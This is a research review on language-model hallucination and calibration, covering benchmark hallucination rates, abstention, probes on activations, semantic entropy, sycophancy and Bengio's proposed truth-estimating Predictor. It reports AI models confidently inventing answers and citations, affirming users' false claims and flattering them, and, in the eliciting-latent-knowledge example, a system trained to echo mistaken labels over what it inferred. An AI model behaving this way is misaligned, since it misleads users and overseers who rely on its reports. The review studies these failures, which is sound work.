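The hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20%, because it answered 10 of the 50 questions it did not get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the 40 it abstained on, its rate rises to 50%, because the same 10 wrong answers are now half of the 20 questions it does not get right. A model can also get a very low rate by knowing little and declining almost everything. On the leaderboard for the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, the lowest rate was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A program that never answered would have had a rate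 of zero, and its net score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

### How fast the rates have moved

Only three of those 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 about a year later, after the company had removed test questions that had become too easy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in 2025, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

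Google's models changed the most. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, or about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon gave 2 wrong answers per hundred on the newer set of questions, but the change in questions can hardly explain so large a drop.

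OpenAI's rate also fell in a single generation, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Greater caution alone would not raise accuracy, so the newer model must also have known more or recalled more of what it knew.

Hallucination rates rose for two Anthropic models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in September, although it was instructed to abstain when unsure. Compared with Claude Fable 5, its accuracy increased from 65.4% to 67.2% and its hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 per hundred questions, so the net score stayed the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* likewise reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination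 rate rose to 50% because the model answered more often when uncertain. The Claude Fable results include some answers from other Claude models, because Anthropic's system redirects requests that its safety filters flag.

Small changes between dates deserve some caution. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5 at its June launch, more than 8 points below its September figure. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grading model in August, which may account for some of the difference.

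The newest models are still improving in accuracy. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure how often either model guesses. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark) reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers who tried the GPT-6.2 models complained of more hallucination. These were early impressions, not controlled measurements.

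None of these results shows which part of a model's training changed its rate. Refusal training could have produced the drops in Google's and OpenAI's models, but so could rewards for accurate confidence, or training that made the models better at following the instruction to abstain. A model with a low rate under that instruction may abstain less often when a user asks a question without it.

Developers now have some incentive to lower the hallucination rate. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that the company's overall ranking gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Gemini 4 Argon would gain about 9.6 points from these two measures combined, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.3. If Argon guessed on every question it now declines and got a tenth of them right, it would gain only about 5.3 points.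 At least one prominent general ranking therefore penalizes guesses that are unlikely to be right.

### Reasoning training and abstention

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, tests a wider range of situations in which a model should decline. Some of its questions have no known answer, some leave out necessary information, and others contain a false premise. The researchers tested 20 models and found that training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasizes. A carefully written prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

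A likely cause is that reasoning training usually rewards only a correct final answer. If every training problem has a solution, training never rewards a model for detecting that a problem lacks a necessary number. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training that rewarded only correctness had a similar effect on stated confidence.

Later models show that strong reasoning and frequent abstention can go together. GPT-6 Astra had its 51% rate at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the newer leaderboard at its "high" setting. However, every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models decline problems that have no solution. A model could become much better at recognizing facts it doesn't know and still try to solve such problems.

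### One model, several hallucination rates

OpenAI reported far lower hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra than Artificial Analysis did. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement from September 3. The first copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to the original values.

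OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Here a few points were enough to halve the reported rate, though they would matter little for a score near 50%. They also changed the apparent improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol from about two-thirds to almost four-fifths. Forlini does not report that OpenAI changed its definition of a hallucination, so the revisions show how much test conditions alone can change a rate.

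The gap between 4.2% and Artificial Analysis's 51% is much larger, and the choice of denominator could explain part of it. If GPT-6 Astra got 60 of every hundred AA-Omniscience questions right, 51% of the other 40 would be about 20 wrong answers per hundred questions. That is still almost five times OpenAI's figure, so the questions must matter too. Artificial Analysis selects hard ones, while a test closer to ordinary use would include many that the model answers easily. GPT-6 Astra hallucinates less than GPT-5.6 Sol in all the published figures, but those figures don't establish a single hallucination rate for it.

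Outsiders can't reconcile the numbers without knowing how OpenAI ran its test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told *Fortune* that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't even give the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said scores often shift in the last days before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test.

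## Do language models already have calibrated beliefs?

If a language model already has a good estimate of what is true, developers only need to make its answers reflect that estimate. Otherwise, they have to build one. Experiments on this question are hard to interpret because three different quantities can look like a belief.

A trivia question in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the difference. It describes a rock singer and guitarist, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis, and asks for his last name. GPT-4 chose "Presley", but the answer is "Perkins". A probability attached to "Presley" could measure any of these:

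- how likely the model is to be right on a question of this kind
- how often people write "Presley" after "Elvis"
- how likely it is that the man described is Elvis Presley

A model that often fails on trick questions could correctly report a low chance of being right without having any information that points to Perkins. It could also give "Presley" a high probability just because the two names often appear together. A truth estimator is supposed to output the probability that the claim itself is true.

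### Asking a model about its own answers

The best-known early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them only pretrained. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True).

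When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were right far more often than the average answer. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

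The models were well calibrated when choosing between lettered options, but much less so when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Comparing several answers is evidently easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The table shows AUC results for the largest model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

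| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ability carried over only partly from trivia to other subjects, where the probabilities were often badly calibrated, mostly too low. A model could also score perfectly on this task without knowing the answers. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick a number at random and be right about three times in four.

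GPT-5 mini, a newer model, shows a similar, imperfect ability. Zong and colleagues tested it on little-known facts, letting it abstain and then asking for its best guess anyway. With their full prompt, the model had abstained on 64% of the questions it then got wrong and on 19% of those it got right. When the prompt simply told it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, the figures were 88% and 53%. In both cases the model had some information about which answers were wrong, but the prompt's wording strongly affected how much of that information it used and how many correct answers it withheld.

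### Why pretraining can produce calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how pretraining, which scores a model on text, could also calibrate its confidence in answers. Suppose that whenever a model gives its top answer a 70% probability, that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% and raising those of the alternatives proportionally would reduce the average pretraining penalty on the choice between the top answer and the alternatives from 0.696 to 0.673. The researchers assume that pretraining finds such easy improvements.

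The model can make this correction only if it can work out, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't need to know which answer is right.

To test this, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and had another language model group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the measure of the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models from four families, using two sets of mathematics problems, a trivia test and SimpleQA. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters.

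A model can be calibrated in this way and still hallucinate constantly. If it doesn't know a person's birthday and spreads its answers over many dates, the most common date makes up a small share of the samples and is rarely right, as calibration requires.

The theory also applies only when the questions resemble the pretraining text and the answers resemble those the text would give. If most pages repeat the same mistake, the mechanism produces probabilities that match how often each answer appears in the text rather than how likely it is to be true.

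### What happens after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4 report provided early evidence that post-training could damage calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in many newer models, most of which became overconfident. They also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version fine-tuned on sample answers was fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further on people's preferences between answers was not. Fine-tuning on sample answers uses the same proper scoring rule as pretraining, while preference training rewards the model for producing the response people favor.

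Reasoning before answering can also make a model miscalibrated, because the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. On school mathematics problems, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on these problems and overconfident on harder ones. Today's chatbots are post-trained and often reason at length, so the good results for pretrained models may not apply to them.

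Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the pretrained versions, on all three measures of confidence and across model sizes. They were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The conflict with findings of harm may come from differences in how the researchers extracted confidence.

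The damage that post-training does to calibration is sometimes easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed a post-trained model's calibration on three tests by raising its temperature to 2.5. A higher temperature spreads the model's probability more evenly, so between two options, a confidence of 95% becomes about 76%. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a correction that uses a pretrained model as a reference and needs no labeled answers. With the small model Gemma-3-12B as the reference, it reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. In these cases, post-training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it.

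### Disagreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it responds to the same question many times. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a library opened. If all ten answers give 1913, in whatever words, the entropy is zero. If eight give 1913 and two give 1911, it is 0.72, and if they are split evenly among five years, it is 2.32. Higher values suggest that the model is guessing.

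Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 and 2024. It works well on short questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.91 on trivia for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The average probability of the answer's tokens did about as well on these questions. On mathematics problems, semantic entropy was clearly better for the smaller model, at 0.85 compared with 0.71 for average token probability. On long answers, an adapted version of semantic entropy reached only about 0.71 to 0.72.

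Semantic entropy, like the consistency check in VeriFY, cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, which is a useful guide to reliability when most errors are guesses that change from one attempt to the next.

### Reading a signal from inside the network

A model might also have information that affects neither its words nor the spread of its answers. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. They collect activations for thousands of answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight for each number. For a new answer with activations h, the probe outputs

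p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is the list of weights and b a constant. If h were just (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the sum in the exponent would be 1.5 and the output about 0.82. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the position of the reading matters. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford", the word that makes the answer right or wrong. The table gives AUC for one of their models, Mistral-7B-Instruct:

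| Method | Trivia | Common-sense pronoun questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe did much better than asking the model, which was no better than guessing on two of the three tests. The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers did not reflect. But AUC measures only ranking, so these results do not show that this information forms a calibrated probability.

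In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified a more specific signal using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2 models, some features were active almost only when the model could recall facts about the named entity, and others almost only when it could not. "Michael Jordan" activated the first kind and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" the second. The same features worked for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

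These features also influenced the models' behavior. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it declined to answer almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

This is good evidence that a model has some information about the limits of its knowledge, but the signal depends on the name rather than on whether the claim is true. A famous player's name would activate the "known" feature whether the birthday next to it was right or wrong. This fits HalluHard's finding that models guess more about obscure real items than about invented ones.

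Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labeled the training examples. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model had an AUC of 0.90. The second version also worked on medical answers (0.91) and even mathematics (0.88), although its training examples included no medical conversations or mathematics problems.

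Probes attached to one model also detected inventions in text by other models, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for their own model's text. These probes can't have relied only on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, since they read a different model's activations. Probes on larger models did better, which suggests that some of the signal comes from facts the reading model has stored. But inventions by different models may also look alike, and a probe could learn those similarities.

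The best probe is still too weak to filter answers automatically. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of genuine items, it catches about 72% of invented ones. If 100 of 1,000 items were invented, it would flag about 72 of them along with 90 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues found that using the probes to reduce hallucination substantially on SimpleQA also removed about half of the correct answers. The labels are imperfect too. A human checker agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50.

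### When the signal fails to carry over

If a model represented truth in one consistent way, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten datasets. Most probes did better than chance on unfamiliar data, but rarely better than the model's token probabilities. The probes generalized mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise reports that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations differs from task to task.

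A probe can fail even when a shared truth signal exists, because it may have learned something that only correlated with truth in its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives evidence for this on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes generalized well across five types of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lie had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So a common direction exists, but researchers needed labeled examples of each kind to find it.

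In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) kept the subject of statements the same but changed the wording. They added typos, negated the statements, translated them into French or Spanish, or put the words in an unusual order. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. As the wording became less like ordinary training text, both the probes and P(True) got worse at separating true statements from false ones, and P(True) declined faster.

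Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so using old probes on new wording can't fully explain the failure. The signal weakened even for questions the model had answered correctly, and larger models were no more robust. Some of the loss may come from trouble reading garbled sentences. That explanation is less convincing for a plain negation, and a model that believes a fact should still believe it when the statement is translated into French.

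*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tests probes on statements that are neither true nor false, as well as on true and false ones. Probes trained on only two categories often labeled the neither-true-nor-false statements "true" or "false" with high confidence. Probes with a third category did much better. A two-way probe can therefore score very well on tests while partly measuring something that only correlates with truth.

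The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that such probes are unlikely to measure what a model believes, and showed that existing ones could fail on negated versions of the sentences they were trained on. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports experiments in which a probe trained in one context failed in another, yet the truth could still be recovered from the same activations. A developer who wants to recover it must still know which contexts to train on.

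### Probabilities that contradict each other

Beliefs that follow the rules of probability must fit together. If a model gives "the bridge is closed" a probability of 70%, it has to give "the bridge is open" 30%. Suppose it gives 50% instead. The two numbers add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong, and lowering both by 10 points would improve the combined Brier score whatever the facts are:

| Probabilities for "closed" and "open" | Penalty if closed | Penalty if open |
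|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The usual version of P(True) hides this problem. Researchers divide the probabilities of "true" and "false" by their total, so the two always add up to 1. To find a contradiction, they have to ask the model about the opposite statement separately.

Damani and colleagues found a related contradiction in models' confidences in mutually exclusive answers. Potash found one between models' direct estimates and the estimates obtained by summing over explanations. The two best models Potash tested were nearly consistent, so incoherence may decline as models improve.

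A model's stated probabilities can also differ from its behavior. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models were told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models stated the figure correctly when asked, but they didn't generate heads with that probability. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60% of the time. Measuring belief by how often a model repeats an answer would suggest that GPT-4o was fairly sure of 7, even though the question has no right answer.

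A model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, the spread of its answers and a probe's output can all differ on the same question. These conflicts make it hard to say that the model has a single belief, and a developer has to choose which measure to trust.

### Telling a common claim from a true one

Most of these tests use questions whose usual answer is also the right one, so they can't distinguish truth from popularity. Questions about common misconceptions can make that distinction. TruthfulQA, a test built from such questions, includes the question of whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The right answer is yes, despite the proverb.

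Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers. Models that had only learned which claims are common should have been overconfident in the misconceptions it tests. GPT-4's results were less encouraging for pretraining. The pretrained model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came from post-training, which also damaged GPT-4's calibration on exam questions.

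Orgad and colleagues found evidence on both sides. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes on the model's activations to recognize different patterns of error. The probes were much better at identifying questions that produced many different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90) than questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer (AUC 0.59 to 0.67).

Yet when the researchers used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, it often picked the right one, even on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer. In some of these groups of questions, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. This is the strongest evidence that a model can hold information about the truth that its most frequent answer contradicts. The result applies only where the right answer appeared at least once, and the researchers had trained the probe on labeled answers to similar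 questions.

The experiments support the claim that models have usable information about whether they are likely to be right, especially on familiar kinds of questions. Pretraining also gives them good estimates of what people write. There is some evidence that they separate truth from popularity, but it is patchy and comes from questions for which someone has already published a correction. Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a judgment about truth as people accept it, and the answer keys in the other experiments also record only what people accept as true. A model that had learned only what well-informed people accept would pass all of these tests, including the ones on misconceptions.

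## Would a separate estimator do better than the cheaper fixes?

A truth estimator has little advantage over a chatbot that abstains when the fact in question was never recorded. Suppose a user wants to know a person's birthday that no document records. If the user submits each date in turn, the estimator should give each one a probability of about 1 in 365. This avoids inventing an answer, but a user who has to pick a date will be right about one time in 365, the same as if a chatbot had said "I don't know".

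The estimator does better than plain abstention when there are clues. If a photo caption places the person's birthday party in June, it can give each date in June a probability of about 1 in 30. But a chatbot trained to express uncertainty could also say "probably in June". A search that found the birth certificate would do better than both. The case for a separate estimator therefore depends on other questions, mainly those where the records are misleading or conflict with each other.

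### Refusal training builds a narrow estimator

To decline at the right times, a model needs some estimate of whether its answer is right. If it should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, it has to determine whether each answer meets that threshold. If developers trained it to follow any threshold they state, and it answered a question at 60% but declined at 70%, its estimate would have to be between the two. They could find the estimate as precisely as they liked by testing thresholds that are closer together.

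A chatbot that states its confidence can take the same inputs as a truth estimator and give the same kind of output, because any true-or-false statement can become a yes-or-no question. The stated confidence covers only the model's own answer, so a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital with 95% confidence hasn't given a probability for Sydney. But a developer can ask whether Sydney is the capital, and if the model answers "no" with 97% confidence, that implies a 3% probability for "yes".

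The chatbot learns from graders who already have the answers, while the Predictor would learn from how well a claim, treated as possibly true, helps explain all the records in its training data. This difference could give the Predictor an advantage where graders have no answer or the wrong one, where many sources repeat the same mistake, or where training has taught the chatbot to please its users.

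### Claims that nobody can grade

A historian might ask whether a minister who resigned "for health reasons" was really avoiding a scandal. Such questions have no answer key, so developers can't use them for confidence training or refusal training. They have to hope that calibration learned on questions with known answers carries over.

Damani and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration learned in one field carries over only partly to others. Graded examples from the target field evidently help a great deal, but there are none for claims that nobody can grade.

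The Predictor would get some training on the minister's case. The minister's stated reason is one of the records to explain, so the Explainer has to propose that the minister was ill, and it might also propose the scandal. Medical bills or a colleague's memoir could then support one explanation over the other. If both explanations predict the same records equally well, the data can't separate them, and the Predictor's answer will depend on its prior.

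Developers could also train an ordinary language model without an answer key by penalizing contradictions, such as probabilities for a claim and its denial that don't add up to 1. This would remove some errors, but a model that gives illness 80% and the alternatives 20% is as consistent as one that reverses the numbers, so the penalty wouldn't favor the more accurate of the two.

### Falsehoods that many people repeat

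In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that language models would assert that the Earth is flat if their training text repeated it often enough. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, provided that the model understands the theory and isn't playing the part of a believer. He added that language models clearly do make the mistakes that most people share, such as biases that lead to discrimination.

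The flat Earth is an easy case because the training text also contains many rebuttals. That may be why Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. A harder case would be a popular mistake that nobody has corrected in print. Suppose thousands of pages state that a certain herb lowers fever, while a database contains temperature readings from a trial in which it had no effect. Ordinary pretraining does little to make a model connect the two. The Predictor's training would penalize it for treating the claim as true if that made the readings hard to explain.

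Most of the cheaper fixes would do badly here. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes a consistency check, a web search returns mostly pages that repeat the mistake, and an answer key written from those pages would reward the mistake. The most promising of these fixes is probably a search agent that finds the readings and analyzes them itself, which requires no separate estimator. Without the readings, nothing in the records would contradict the popular claim, and the Predictor would probably rate it as likely to be true too.

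### Sources that copy one another

As the bridge example showed, ten reports copied from one source are little better evidence than one. A retrieval system can catch some copying with little extra work by grouping passages with nearly identical wording and following citations back to the original. It will miss the shared source when ten journalists each write their own article after talking to the same unnamed official. Bengio's team wants the Predictor to infer such shared origins, and the source labels that contextualization adds would help. But developers could attach the same labels to the documents they give an ordinary language model, so some of the benefit might come from better-labeled data rather than the new training objective.

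Ordinary pretraining already teaches models something about sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Each prompt contained a claim, and the experiment varied who made it and how reliable that source was supposed to be. The pretrained models ranked the sources in the same order as their post-trained versions did. This is only a first step toward what the Predictor would have to do, because working out that ten sources share an origin is harder than judging the reliability of one.

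### Answers bent to please the user

The cheaper fixes have nearly eliminated fake citations, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented a citation. This test was part of a larger Stanford study that retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For 22 of the findings, a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

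Invented references are still common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimated that papers and preprints from 2025 contained 146,932 of them. Those papers were written before the models of late 2026 existed, so the two results are compatible. The HalluHard results also showed that a model can cite a real reference and still summarize it inaccurately. Queen and Zou found that hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names of software packages had lessened but not disappeared.

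Their results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were mixed. Models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers for false ones when a user challenged them, but their praise followed the user's preferences more than before.

Some models still agree with a false claim if a user keeps repeating it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study of seven models in which a user insisted on falsehoods, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of responses affirmed the claim. Even the highest rate is fairly low, and the gap between models suggests that ordinary development can greatly reduce such responses.

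Developers may have a commercial reason to leave some flattery in place. Cheng (2026) found that, when asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments on participants' real conflicts, sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the model. Progress in reducing sycophancy can also be uneven. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, but also that one model's behavior through the same API reversed completely within two months.

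Bengio blames such behavior on both imitation and training on human approval, and the experiment on 13 model versions supports both explanations. Every pretrained model deferred to claims in the prompt. Pretrained models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did. This seems to conflict with Queen and Zou's finding that models have largely stopped doing so. However, Queen and Zou measured a trend across many newer models, and under their definition a finding can expire even if a few models still show the effect strongly.

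Crude attempts to remove sycophancy can do damage. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a tiny set of weights supporting sycophancy. The models became much less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A model should believe a user who gives her own name and doubt one who insists that squares have five sides. The Predictor would treat both statements as things the user said and infer what best explains them, which in principle is the right way to tell them apart.

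A separate estimator would help less with flattering praise. "Your poem is wonderful" expresses a taste, much like "Red is the best color", which the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* would record only as someone's preference. The Predictor could estimate how many readers would enjoy the poem, but another program would write the reply, and that program's developers would still have to decide how flattering the reply should be.

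### Getting a model to report what it knows

Paul Christiano and colleagues raised the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to predict the readings on a patient's monitor. The system detects that a sensor has slipped and that the patient is getting worse, although the display looks normal. The hospital also trains it to answer "Is the patient stable?", using labels from doctors who saw only the display.

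The system could learn to report what it has inferred about the patient, or it could learn to predict what a doctor looking at the display would say. Both strategies give the same answers as long as the sensor works. When the sensor slips, the doctors wrongly label the patient stable, so training rewards the system for predicting their label and penalizes it for honestly reporting what it inferred. More labels of the same kind would not help.

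Bengio's view of current models is closer to his critics' than the case for a separate estimator might suggest. When Wiblin proposed in the 80,000 Hours interview that language models already represent the truth internally and then distort it, Bengio completely agreed. He objects that nobody can reliably get that truth by asking, because a language model answers as some person would. Researchers can look for it directly with probes, but probes need labeled examples and often fail on new kinds of statements.

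He proposes to ask by using the Predictor's factual phrasing. The system would use ordinary language for both its observations and its inferences, so "the sensor has slipped" should mean the same thing in either role. This method would not recover knowledge that the network never expresses in words.

Bengio argues that people could trust the Predictor's confident answers anyway. In his 2025 talk, he treated it as sorting statements into true, false and unknown, after training on statements whose truth is certain. If it can deduce things that no person could, he argued, at worst it would learn to label as true only what people could have deduced, and to call the rest unknown. It would then fail to report some truths it could deduce, but it would not call a false statement true.

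The argument applies directly only to statements that one can deduce from the data. For an uncertain event, Bengio would instead ask, for example, whether the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer even though the harm itself is uncertain, so a system with enough computing power could answer it.

If Bengio is right, this would be enough to prevent most hallucinations, which are confident falsehoods. But the argument assumes that when the system fails, it stays silent. In the hospital example, a system that imitates doctors would confidently report that the patient is stable. The factual records would rule this out only if they included enough cases in which a measurement showed that the doctors were wrong.

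When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift, which is a version of this problem. He had arguments against this happening but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the Predictor interprets the variables as a normal language model would. That test could catch a bizarre meaning, but perhaps not "what a doctor would say", since the language model might have learned that meaning too.

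### Could training produce a good estimator?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin worried that a database of settled facts would alarm people trained in the humanities. Bengio replied that the least contestable facts are easy to get, because they include computer-checked proofs and the outputs of programs. Recorded scientific observations would add more. Engineers would classify whole databases instead of judging each statement, and he expected a small percentage of errors to make little difference.

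He also said that the system needs verified facts, but that their subject hardly matters. They mainly serve to teach the network the form of a statement about the world, as opposed to a report of what someone said. Developers could then use that form to ask about psychology or politics.

This makes the shortage of verified facts less serious, but the network must apply to human motives a form it learned largely from mathematics and programs. Wiblin could imagine this either working well or failing. Bengio expected that if it failed, the network would be unsure and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a safe way to fail, but neural networks can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar material.

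*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique of the 2025 design, argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, however much data it has. A commenter replied that a system can use simple assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that this would produce an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

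Bengio answered in the interview that the system can learn from records of what other people and machines did and what happened next. It could also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, and a separate safety check could approve that experiment. This seems adequate if someone has already done the relevant experiment, but otherwise the estimator should report uncertainty. That would limit its usefulness to science, but it wouldn't be a hallucination.

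The critique also raises two problems that concern safety more than accuracy. Training on human text might bring back the malicious characters that Bengio wants to avoid, and an answer about how to cure cancer might recommend building a dangerous AI agent. The 2026 design addresses the first problem by recording human text as things people said, and the second by estimating the harm of releasing an answer.

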